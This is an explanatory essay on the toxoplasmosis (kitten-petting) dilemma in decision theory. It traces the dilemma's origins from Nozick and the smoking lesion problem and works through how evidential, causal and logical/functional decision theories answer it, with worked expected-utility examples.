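# The toxoplasmosis dilemma in decision theory

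## The kitten experiment, its numbers and its history

The toxoplasmosis dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. You can pet a kitten or leave it alone. People who choose to pet the kitten carry the toxoplasmosis parasite more often than people who don't, but this kitten is free of it, so petting cannot infect you. The question is whether you should still avoid petting the kitten because doing so would be evidence that you already carry the parasite.

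Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, gave the case its present form in *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* in August 2016. He published it on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that has since closed. The parasite had entered the decision theory literature in 2013, and problems with this structure go back to 1969. Philosophers designed them to separate what an act causes from what it is a sign of. The two usually coincide. Regular exercise, for example, is both a sign of good health and a cause of it, so nobody has to ask which of these is the reason to exercise. The question does matter for the kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection but doesn't cause it.

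### The experiment

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that passes between cats and rats. Infected rats lose some of their aversion to the smell of cats, which makes cats more likely to eat them and pick up the parasite. Humans catch it too, and in the thought experiment, infection also makes them fonder of cats.

Arbital's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* describes an imaginary study under four conditions:

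- Each subject receives $10 for taking part.
- The experimenters tell the subjects that toxoplasmosis exists.
- They present a cute kitten that they have tested and found clean.
- The subject may pet the kitten for five minutes, or stop there and go home.

Of the subjects who pet the kitten, 20% turn out to have latent toxoplasmosis, the lasting, non-acute form of the infection, compared with 10% of those who don't. You are now a subject in a similar experiment. Petting the kitten would give you 1,000 units of pleasure, and having latent toxoplasmosis takes away 10,000,000. You either already have the infection or you don't. Do you pet the kitten?

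Everybody gets the $10, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The original subjects knew only that the disease exists, whereas you also know the study's results. You are therefore not quite one of them, which matters when you apply the decision theories.

To compare the two options, decision theorists use expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the probability that you have the infection. Then:

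- Expected utility of petting = 1,000 − 10,000,000 × *p*
- Expected utility of refraining = −10,000,000 × *p*

If *p* is 15% in both lines, petting comes to −1,499,000 and refraining to −1,500,000, so petting is better by 1,000. The difference is the same for any other value of *p*, as long as both lines use the same value. But if *p* is higher for petting than for refraining by more than 0.01 percentage points, refraining is better, and the study found a difference of 10 percentage points. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether you should use the study's two rates, one in each line, or a single rate in both.

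### The causal graph

Petting infects nobody, but petters are infected more often because infection makes people fonder of cats and so more likely to pet them. Arbital has only a note to insert a causal diagram at this point. In the intended diagram, arrows run from cause to effect: from infection to fondness for cats, from fondness to petting, and from infection to bad health. No arrow runs from petting to infection or to health.

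Infection is then a common cause of petting and bad health, so the two correlate although neither causes the other. If you saw a stranger pet the kitten, you should think it more likely that the stranger is ill, but you would be wrong to tell them to stop.

In the graph, fondness for kittens also screens off petting from infection, which means that once you know whether someone is fond of kittens, learning whether they petted one tells you nothing more about whether they are infected. The table shows how this can be true with the study's overall rates unchanged. Its 4,000 subjects are hypothetical, with numbers chosen to match Arbital's 20% and 10%.

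| | Petted the kitten | Refrained | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fond of cats | 1,500, of whom 375 infected | 500, of whom 125 infected | 25% either way |
| Not fond of cats | 500, of whom 25 infected | 1,500, of whom 75 infected | 5% either way |
| Everyone | 2,000, of whom 400 infected | 2,000, of whom 200 infected | 20% against 10% |

Over the whole group, petting is evidence of infection. But among people who are fond of cats, petting makes no difference to the infection rate, which is 25% for petters and non-petters alike, and among people who are not fond of cats the rate is 5% either way. The overall difference arises only because most of the petters are fond of cats. A blood test that showed for certain whether you had the parasite would screen off both your fondness and your petting, so neither would be further evidence about your health.

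You can use the upper rows of the table only if you know which one applies to you, and much of the argument over evidential decision theory is about whether you know this.

### Three theories and Newcomb's problem

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen, as calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that the probabilities of the outcomes must depend on the option causally, not just evidentially. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which you choose as if setting the output of your decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

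Under the simple form of EDT, you should leave the kitten alone, while under CDT and LDT you should pet it. The three theories divide differently on Newcomb's problem, the older and more famous puzzle on which this one is based.

In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already studied you and put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. The contents are fixed by the time you choose.

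| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one, whatever was predicted, so CDT recommends it. Yet most people who take both get only $1,000. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) calculate that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. EDT recommends taking one box because of that difference, and LDT also recommends it, for another reason.

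Yudkowsky picked the kitten's stakes to resemble those of Newcomb's problem. Both problems set a sure 1,000 against evidence worth 1,000,000. In the kitten problem, that value comes from a ten-percentage-point difference in the chance of losing 10,000,000, which is worth exactly 1,000,000.

### Where the example came from

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in a 1969 paper, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. The same paper contains the precursor to the kitten case. As Schmidtz and Wright retell it, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu, but not Tom, died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete. He reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career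 on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was.

Nozick did not name this class of problem. Gibbard and Harper (1978) did, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. In their version, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that charismatic kings rarely do such things, while uncharismatic kings often do and tend to lose their thrones. Their sneaky and ignoble bearing provokes the revolts, so sending for the woman would be a sign of a coming revolt but would not contribute to one. According to Arbital, Solomon's problem, and later the smoking lesion, played a large part in the invention of causal decision theory and its wide adoption over evidential decision theory.

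The smoking lesion problem replaces the throne with lung cancer. It assumes a hypothesis associated with the statistician Ronald Fisher, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a defective gene causes both the habit and the disease. Philosophers often make the common cause a lesion instead, hence the name. If the premise holds and you enjoy smoking, you gain pleasure and lose nothing by smoking.

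Everybody knows that the premise, that smoking doesn't cause cancer, is false. Schmidtz and Wright show how this can distort readers' answers. If you are unsure whether smoking causes cancer, you should consider both possibilities, and smoking is the better act only if it doesn't. A reader who can't fully set aside what they know about tobacco will therefore decline to smoke for good causal reasons, and their answer will be mistaken for support for EDT. Solomon's problem has a milder form of the same weakness, because stealing people's wives plausibly does cause revolts.

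Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the paper that set out an early member of the LDT family, dropped both stories on these grounds. He pointed to psychological research in which people faced with a syllogism often go for the conclusion that common sense favours, whatever the premises entail. His replacement is about chewing gum, on which few readers have medical opinions. One study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of everyone else. A later study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

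| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects people in both rows. It looks deadly in the first study because carriers of the gene are the ones who chew it. (The two studies are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can reach 90% and no mixture of 99% and 11% can fall to 10%, but this does not affect the argument.) Chewing gum has a medical benefit, whereas petting the kitten is merely pleasant, but in both cases the act is a sign of a fatal or costly condition that it does not cause. The example's drawbacks are that CGTA is invented and that the reader has to take in two studies and a table before reaching the puzzle.

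The parasite version of the problem appeared in 2013, in a paper by Alex Altair, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. MIRI (2013) announced the paper on 19 April of that year, and a copy went online again a decade later. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, calls the case the "toxoplasmosis problem". The act is adoring cats, with no kitten involved, and it brings a small utility *s*, while the parasite brings a chance of symptoms with a large disutility *B*. Altair derives the exact gap in probability at which an evidential reasoner gives up the cats. He replaced the smoking example for the familiar reason that knowing the truth about cigarettes makes it hard to consult only your intuitions about decision principles. He wanted a variant from real life, and the parasite supplied a mechanism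 that biologists were already discussing.

Adoring cats is an awkward thing to choose, and the next version replaced it with something a person can simply do. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018, first released in 2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter credit the problem to Altair and hand the agent an adorable little kitten. They too call the smoking lesion confusing, because everyone now knows that smoking causes lung cancer. They study artificial agents that are part of the environment they reason about, and they use the kitten to balance Newcomb's problem, so that readers don't conclude that EDT is the better theory overall.

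Arbital's version of August 2016 therefore came third. Yudkowsky added the experimental protocol, the rates, the stakes and the assurance that the kitten is healthy. He edited *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* again on 26 May 2026, making a slight change that labels the older forms of the problem "more confusing". One copy of the revised text is missing the list of four conditions, so its readers see the 20% and 10% figures without the experiment that produced them.

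### Cat lovers and the parasite

The parasite story has a weakness similar to the one that undermined the smoking lesion. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's information page *Toxoplasmosis*, cats are the only animals that shed the parasite's hardy egg-like stage, the oocyst, in their stool. People who adore cats presumably keep more of them and clean more litter trays, so in real life fondness for cats may well lead to infection. Altair's agent would then have a causal reason to hold back.

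Testing the kitten removes that reason, because a clean kitten can't infect you. The objection may still be right about the imaginary study. Perhaps some of the people who petted kittens in it had caught the parasite years earlier from their own cats, in which case part of the correlation exists because fondness for cats led to infection. But you would have a causal reason to refuse only if these five minutes of petting could infect you.

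It is unclear whether the parasite changes how people feel about cats. Jaroslav Flegr, an evolutionary biologist at Charles University in Prague, has argued that the dormant parasite may alter people's behaviour, including their preference for certain scents. The idea that infection makes people like cats more gained support from 2011, according to Arbital, and newspapers wrote about "crazy cat lady syndrome". Altair described the attraction to cats in humans as untested speculation. By 2016 Arbital carried a warning that the human studies may have failed to replicate, and Yudkowsky kept it in the May 2026 revision.

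The dilemma does not depend on the studies being right, because it stipulates the 20%, the 10% and that the effect is real. Altair had assumed even less, since his agent only has to believe in the causal graph.

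## Evidential decision theory: why it refuses the kitten, and the defence that it need not

Under evidential decision theory, you calculate an act's expected utility from the probability of each state of the world given that you perform the act:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × U(*S*, *A*)

*A* is the act, *S* runs over the states (here, infected or not), and U(*S*, *A*) is the utility of doing *A* in that state. If you adopt the study's two infection rates as your own conditional probabilities, the sum is short:

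- V(pet) = 1,000 − 0.20 × 10,000,000 = −1,999,000
- V(refrain) = −0.10 × 10,000,000 = −1,000,000

Refraining wins by 999,000.

Altair worked out when the answer would flip. Write *s* for the small pleasure and *B* for the large loss. Petting is then worth *s* − *B* × P(ill | pet) and refraining is worth −*B* × P(ill | refrain), so EDT favours petting only if

*s* / *B* > P(ill | pet) − P(ill | refrain)

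With Arbital's numbers, the left side is 0.0001 and the right side is 0.10, a thousand times larger. EDT would recommend petting the kitten only if you valued the pleasure at more than 1,000,000 units. For Altair, the exact threshold matters less than its existence. CDT has no such threshold and recommends petting the kitten for any pleasure above zero.

### The case for refusing

Refusing to pet the kitten looks silly to many people, but there is a serious argument for it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) rejects EDT but states its case fairly. To work out how much utility you would get from an act, you should consider only the worlds in which you perform it. In the worlds where you pet the kitten, you are infected 20% of the time, and it seems odd to ignore that information.

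Evidentialists can also point out that the people in the imaginary study who refrained are better off by 999,000 on average. The same kind of comparison, called "Why ain'cha rich?", is a standard argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". You leave the kitten alone to avoid learning something bad, even though your choice has no effect on whether it is true. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, answers that the charge covers several things. EDT does not, for example, recommend taking a pill that makes you believe all is well, because you know when you decide that people who take such pills are no healthier.

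A causal theorist will say that this comparison of results uses the wrong groups. Petters do better than refrainers by 1,000 among the infected, and by the same amount among the healthy. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a fairer comparison, using the smoking lesion as the example. It considers a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory. If people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and the theory affects their welfare only through their acts, the population does at least as well under CDT as under EDT.

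If everyone refused the kitten, each person would miss out on 1,000 units of pleasure, and their refusal would cure nobody. I think this is a strong reply to the argument from results, at least for this problem.

### If every evidential reasoner refrains

The original calculation applies the study's statistics to you as if you were one of its subjects. But if you follow EDT, and everyone who follows EDT refuses the kitten, then infected and healthy EDT agents behave identically, so your refusal is no evidence of whether you are infected.

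Sjölander's model shows how far this goes. In it, an EDT or CDT agent's theory and beliefs settle what the agent does. If everybody followed one of these theories, the lesion would have no effect on who smokes, so the correlation has to come from people who choose in some other way. (The model assumes that the lesion leaves people's beliefs and their choice of theory alone, though Sjölander notes that one can drop this.)

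Arbital argues that an EDT agent would still refuse to pet the kitten. Refraining no longer indicates the study's 10% chance of toxoplasmosis, only the base rate for all subjects. If that rate is 15%, refraining is worth −1,500,000. But if you learned that you had petted the kitten, you would also learn that some EDT agents pet kittens, and you would have to ask why. If petting still indicates a 20% chance of toxoplasmosis, it is worth −1,999,000, which is 499,000 less than refraining.

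The weak point is the 20% figure, which describes people who petted the kitten without having read the study. An EDT agent who pets after reading it is a different case. If you would attribute your petting to a random slip, your risk is 15% either way and petting is better by 1,000. But the stakes are high enough that refraining is still better if you think there is more than a 0.2% chance that petting signals a 20% risk, and that otherwise it signals nothing. Arbital's answer therefore holds unless you are almost certain that infection would have had nothing to do with your petting the kitten.

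### The wrong comparison group

A more general version of the complaint, which circulated in online discussions in 2013, holds that EDT's rule is fine but the probabilities are wrong. On this view, when the simple EDT agent imagines petting the kitten and concludes that the risk is 20%, it makes a selection error by treating itself as a random draw from the people who petted.

By analogy, people who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but you would be foolish to infer that you will turn out to be rich if you throw away your own, because you would know you did it to test a theory. The right comparison group is something like "sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances", and the petters in the study are not that group. The person who made this argument admitted to not knowing exactly what the group should be and later retracted the argument, although others continued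 to defend it.

The most forceful reply came from medical statistics. Patients who receive combination therapy for HIV die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. A doctor who put the recorded death rates into EDT's formula would withhold a treatment that saves lives. Statisticians can often work out the treatment's true effect, sometimes even without records of how ill the patients were, but they do so by using a causal graph to calculate what would happen if the doctor intervened. Critics say that anyone who puts that number into EDT's formula is in fact using CDT.

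Defenders answer that a decision theory covers how to act on probabilities, not how to estimate them, and that no sensible evidentialist would estimate them by blindly counting records. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, thinks this concedes too much, because if both camps may justify their probabilities however they like, no difference between the theories remains.

Vassend also argues that correcting for common causes would not be enough to reproduce causal reasoning. Suppose your computer mostly works and you know nothing about repairs. It seems plain that leaving it alone won't change its chance of working and that tinkering will lower it. But these judgements can't both be true of conditional probabilities if you might do either, because the overall chance of the computer working is an average of its chances under each option. If the chance is lower given that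 you tinker, it must be higher than the overall chance given that you leave the computer alone.

An evidentialist therefore needs a way to get the corrected probabilities from evidence the agent already has, without using a causal rule.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, supplies one. For the kitten it runs like this:

1. Infection affects your choice by making you fonder of cats, and you feel this as an urge to pet the kitten.
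2. You notice the urge before you act. This is bad news, and you raise your estimate of your risk at once.
3. Among people with the same urge, those who pet and those who refrain are infected equally often.
4. Petting therefore adds no further bad news, and you may as well enjoy it.

If you know that you are fond of cats, the relevant rate in the hypothetical table of 4,000 subjects is 25% for both acts. Petting then has the higher expected value by exactly 1,000, as it does whenever the two rates are equal.

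Conditioning on the urge is still recognisably EDT, which always required you to use all your evidence, including the urge. In Vassend's causal description, the urge lies on the path from the common cause to the act, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the common cause.

The defence assumes that you can observe your urge, but you would have to do so with near certainty. Suppose the table describes people like you, and you are 99% sure that you are fond of cats. If you pet the kitten, you become 99.7% sure, and your risk of infection is 24.9%. If you refrain, you drop to 97.1%, and your risk is 24.4%. That gap of half a percentage point is worth about 52,000 units, so EDT still recommends refusing. It would recommend petting only if you were about 99.98% sure that you were fond of cats, and few people are that sure.

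Some evidentialists accept that a person who can't read their own urges should leave the kitten alone. Johannes Treutlein, in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, grants that once you notice the tickle you lose your "evidential power", since you can learn nothing new from your act. Until then you still have that power, and Treutlein thinks you should use it.

The defence also assumes that infection affects petting only through the urge. But the parasite might also weaken self-restraint, making infected people likelier to pet the kitten than uninfected people with the same urge. Petting would then be evidence of infection even for someone who already knew they had the urge, and EDT would again refuse if infection were more than 0.01 percentage points likelier given petting than given not petting. Anyone who wants a counterexample to EDT can add this effect to the case. *When to Take One Box,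 When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) includes a condition of this kind in Newcomb's problem, requiring that nothing you know, not even an initial leaning towards one box, change how likely you think the prediction is to be right, given your choice.

### Metatickles

Eells did not want his defence to depend on a distinct felt urge. He replaced it with a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing your beliefs and desires. His key assumption is that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving that person beliefs and desires which make the act look best. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps for a smoking gene, and they carry over directly. Let *T* be the metatickle:

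- Given *T*, infection makes no difference to what you do: P(pet | *T*, infected) = P(pet | *T*, not infected).
- Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so what you do is no evidence of infection: P(infected | *T*, pet) = P(infected | *T*, refrain).
- Petting tells you about your health only by telling you about infection, so it is no evidence about your health either.

A rational agent who knows *T* will get the same answer from EDT as from CDT. Eells also had to rule out a cause that changes the agent's decision rule. He thought the agent's training and general make-up would outweigh any such influence.

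Lewis agreed that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also apply to the rest of us. Some people's choices depend on more than their beliefs and desires, and some people can't tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory is too demanding for real people. CDT, for instance, requires weighing all the relevant causal relationships. Huttegger concludes that we should compare the best version of each theory to learn which is the better guide. That seems a fair way to judge theories, but it is less help to a real subject, who needs 99.98% certainty when deciding about the kitten.

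### Thinking it over

Another gap in Eells's argument is that he never quite explained how you come to know your metatickle. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to model this as a process of deliberation, and found that the process can get stuck. Skyrms and Huttegger both work with Newcomb's problem, but Khan shows that the mathematics is the same for the smoking case, and therefore for the kitten.

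You start out undecided. As you deliberate, you become more confident that you will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Your expectation about what you will do is evidence about whether you are infected, so the gap between the two infection rates narrows as you become surer. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes completely only when you are certain of your choice.

Suppose you begin fifty-fifty on whether to pet the kitten, with a gap of ten percentage points. Refraining looks better, so you lean towards it, and the gap shrinks. When it reaches 0.01 points, the two acts are tied and deliberation stops. You end up almost sure that you will refrain. If you had started nearly certain that you would pet the kitten, you would have ended up petting it. So EDT and CDT don't reliably agree.

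Eells responded by adding an urgency to decide, which pushes people out of indecision. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, and changes a different assumption. In his model, the gap keeps closing as long as you keep learning about your own attitudes, whether or not you are close to a decision. You may lean towards refraining at first, but at the point where Skyrms's agent stops, you still have more to learn. As you learn it, the gap falls below 0.01 points, petting becomes the better act, and you begin to lean towards it. From almost any starting point, you end up certain that you will pet the kitten.

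I find Huttegger's version the more natural of the two, because a tie between two options seems no reason to stop thinking when more thought could still break it. He limits it to people who act with "integrity", meaning that only their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they endorse determine their choice. If you suspect that hidden factors also influence your choice, deliberation may never close the gap.

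Khan found another limit, in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has told you that he is coming for you tomorrow, and he is very good at predicting where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

For the kitten, the two acts tie when the difference between two conditional probabilities equals Altair's threshold. Deliberation shrinks that difference until it falls below the threshold, and you then prefer to pet the kitten. In Death in Damascus, the acts tie when the sum of two conditional probabilities is 0.9: the probability that Death is in Aleppo if you stay, and the probability that he is there if you flee. If deliberation moves the two towards each other by equal steps, their sum never changes, so whether you stay or flee depends on the beliefs you started with. A causal theorist who deliberates settles on a 0.474 probability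 of fleeing, and Huttegger's agent reaches that answer only under very contrived conditions. The method can therefore reconcile EDT with CDT over the kitten, but it does not reconcile them in general.

### A counterexample without a tickle

Isaacs and Levinstein looked for a case in which EDT manages the news and the tickle defence fails. In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John then sees a coloured light in each of two rounds. Each time, the light has a 90% probability of matching the coin, with green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and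 must decide whether to pay.

If he doesn't pay, the red light has not been rigged and his chance of torture is 90%. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. His chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7% in a version where the two lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a technical dispute about how to treat repeated experiences. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided he minds torture enough.

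But the coin has already landed, and people who pay suffer torture exactly as often as people who don't. Paying the dollar only makes John see red lights more often, each slightly less alarming. CDT and functional decision theory both recommend keeping the money. The tickle defence does not help him, because the meaning of the red light depends on what he actually does, and no prior urge screens that off. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably give a different answer if it also required a choice to still look best once made, but they doubt that such requirements work.

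The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument also counts against EDT here, since those who pay end up poorer. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another case, a series of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Weatherson doesn't treat this as decisive, because for almost any two theories you can find a case that favours either one. John's dollar is harder to excuse in that way, because it buys him only a better opinion of his chances, which is what Lewis accused EDT of recommending.

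## Causal and logical decision theory: two routes to petting the kitten

Causal decision theory (CDT) has no need of a tickle defence, because it never assigns different infection rates to petting and refraining. Its formula differs from EDT's in one place:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | do(*A*)) × U(*S*, *A*)

EDT conditions on the act, whereas CDT uses the probability of each state given that something sets your act from outside. Here, "do" means setting the act in this way.

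Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, explains the difference with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

The first is almost certainly true. You know that somebody shot Kennedy, so if you learn that it wasn't Oswald, you conclude that it was someone else. The second is probably false if you think that Oswald acted alone. To judge it, you imagine the world exactly as it was until Oswald's decision, change only that decision, and work out what would have followed.

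A similar pair of conditionals applies to the kitten. If you did pet the kitten, you are more likely to be infected. But if you hadn't petted it, you would have been no healthier. EDT relies on the first kind of conditional and CDT on the second.

### Cutting the arrow

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to calculate the second kind from a causal graph. In the kitten's graph, the probability of any complete story is a product of four factors:

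P(infection) × P(fondness | infection) × P(petting | fondness) × P(health | infection)

To calculate what would happen if you petted the kitten, you delete the arrow from fondness to petting, which removes the third factor, and set petting to "yes". This can change only what is downstream of petting, which includes your pleasure. Infection is upstream, so its probability stays at its prior value, *p*, whether you set petting to "yes" or "no". Both lines of the expected-utility calculation therefore use the same *p*, and the expected utility of petting is 1,000 higher regardless of the study's results.

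The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument about Newcomb's problem that also applies to the kitten. Suppose a friend has seen your blood test and wants the best for you. Whether the test was positive or negative, your friend will tell you to pet the kitten, since you may as well have the pleasure. You know what your friend would say, so you can follow the advice without hearing it.

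### The right choice with the wrong forecast

After deciding to pet the kitten, a CDT agent can conclude from the study that its own risk is 20%. In Yudkowsky's telling, it doesn't regret the choice, because if it had left the kitten alone, its risk would still have been 20% and it would have missed out on petting the kitten.

But the agent did choose using the wrong risk. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* shows this with smaller numbers. Being healthy is worth $100, being infected is worth nothing, and petting adds $1. The risk of infection is 10% beforehand and 20% once you have seen yourself pet the cat. CDT's formula gives $91 for petting and $90 for refraining. The $1 difference is correct, but people who pet the cat average $81, not $91.

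This kind of error is harmless until a second decision depends on it. Suppose the experimenters also sell a cure for 1,700,000 units, and you must decide whether to buy it at the same time as you decide whether to pet the kitten. The cure is too expensive if your risk of infection is 15%, which is an expected loss of 1,500,000, but worth buying if the risk is 20%, which is an expected loss of 2,000,000. An agent that calculates with 15% will pet the kitten, decline the cure, and immediately regret declining.

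The usual remedy is ratification, which means updating on the choice you are about to make and checking that it still looks best:

1. You notice that you are inclined to pet the kitten.
2. You raise your estimate of *p*, say from 15% to 20%.
3. You recalculate both expected utilities with the new *p*.
4. If petting still comes out ahead, you pet the kitten. Otherwise you start again with your new inclination.

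The new *p* goes into both lines, so petting still comes out 1,000 ahead and the process ends after one round. If the cure is available, you would switch to petting the kitten and buying the cure, and another round would not change that plan. Ratification uses the same news as the tickle defence, but CDT already recommended petting, so the news only corrects the forecast.

### When no choice is stable

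Ratification can also fail to reach a stable decision. In Death in Damascus, deciding to flee to Aleppo is evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better, but deciding to stay is evidence that he will be in Damascus, which makes fleeing look better. An agent that switches completely each time will alternate between the two decisions forever.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, shows that an agent that adjusts its beliefs gradually can settle on beliefs that make the two acts look equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, calculate that if survival is worth 1,000,000 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1,000, this happens when the agent is 50.05% sure that it will stay.

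Yudkowsky objects that this agent still acts as if it has about an even chance of surviving, although it knows that Death will find it. It would pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the agent survives, then immediately try to sell it. That is a serious problem for CDT, but it doesn't arise in the original kitten dilemma, because no change in your beliefs can reverse the 1,000-unit advantage of petting.

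### Egan's counterexample

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT gives the wrong answer in cases very close to this one. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* retells his example, which modifies a case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In Egan's version, the gene still makes people smoke, but it now makes smokers vulnerable to cancer, so a carrier who never smokes is safe. Susan mildly prefers smoking. Because the gene is rare, CDT uses a low prior probability that she has it and recommends smoking. But if she smokes, she very probably has the gene, and smoking is then likely to give her cancer. EDT recommends not smoking, which seems right.

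The recipe works on many counterexamples to EDT. You take the common cause of an act and a harm, and turn it into a common cause of the act and of the act's being harmful. For the kitten, suppose that infection does no damage by itself but makes people allergic to kittens, and that an allergic reaction costs 6,000. Refraining is then worth nothing either way, and the value of petting depends on what you expect to do:

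| What you expect to do | Chance that you are infected | Expected value of petting |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10% | 1,000 − 600 = 400 |
| Undecided | 15% | 1,000 − 900 = 100 |
| Pet the kitten | 20% | 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 |

If you start undecided, CDT recommends petting, although people who pet lose 200 on average. EDT compares −200 with zero and refrains.

Armendt defends CDT with what he calls the Simple Response. He discusses another of Egan's cases, in which Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. CDT endorses shooting while Mary thinks she probably lacks the lesion. Once she finds that she prefers to shoot, she has reason to think she has it, and CDT then endorses not shooting. On Armendt's view, Egan mistakenly judges CDT by advice that was right for Mary's earlier beliefs, even though those beliefs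 have changed. In the same way, CDT endorses petting the altered kitten at 15% but not at 20%.

This answers the charge that CDT tells people to do what they confidently expect to hurt them. But it doesn't make CDT recommend refraining, which Egan and the people he consulted found the obvious answer. Once you expect to refrain, your risk falls to 10% and petting looks better again. The two acts tie when the risk is one in six. If the risk rises linearly with your confidence that you will pet, they tie when you are two-thirds sure you will. Armendt holds that an agent at such a point may pick either act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers whether CDT should instead recommend a state of indecision here.

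One commenter on the retelling pointed out that a causal quantity from epidemiology, the "effect of treatment on the treated", fits Egan's cases better. It measures what an act does to the kind of people who naturally choose it. Natural petters gain 1,000 by petting the original kitten and lose 200 by petting the altered one. But by the same approach, natural refrainers should pet the altered kitten, for a gain of 400. The recommendation is therefore stable only if your natural inclination is fixed and you can observe it before deciding.

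*Smokers and psychos* argues instead that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. Those cases would then give people who already accept CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem no new reason to abandon CDT.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Logical decision theory (LDT) recommends petting the kitten by changing what you imagine yourself choosing. Its best-known formal version is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Soares set out in their 2017 paper. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

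Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can expect the other to show it too, because both depend on the same arithmetic, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It is narrower than correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match, but the colour of one doesn't depend on the colour of the other.

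An FDT agent adds a node to its graph for the output of its own decision function. Arrows run from this logical node to everything that depends on the output, wherever the function runs. The agent then chooses by this formula:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is the graph, *x* is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. The function appears on both sides because the agent's model contains a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. A program can contain an accurate description of itself before it has computed its output, so the definition is not viciously circular.

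CDT's formula has the same form as FDT's, with do(ACT = *a*) in place of do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*). A CDT agent sets one physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of the function that produces the act. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has modelled that function and the prediction changes with its output.

In the kitten case, the parasite neither runs your decision function nor predicts it, so no arrow leads from the logical node to infection. The risk stays at *p* whether the output is set to "pet" or "refrain", and petting again comes out ahead by 1,000. As Arbital puts it, you couldn't make yourself free of toxoplasmosis by having your algorithm output "don't pet the kitten".

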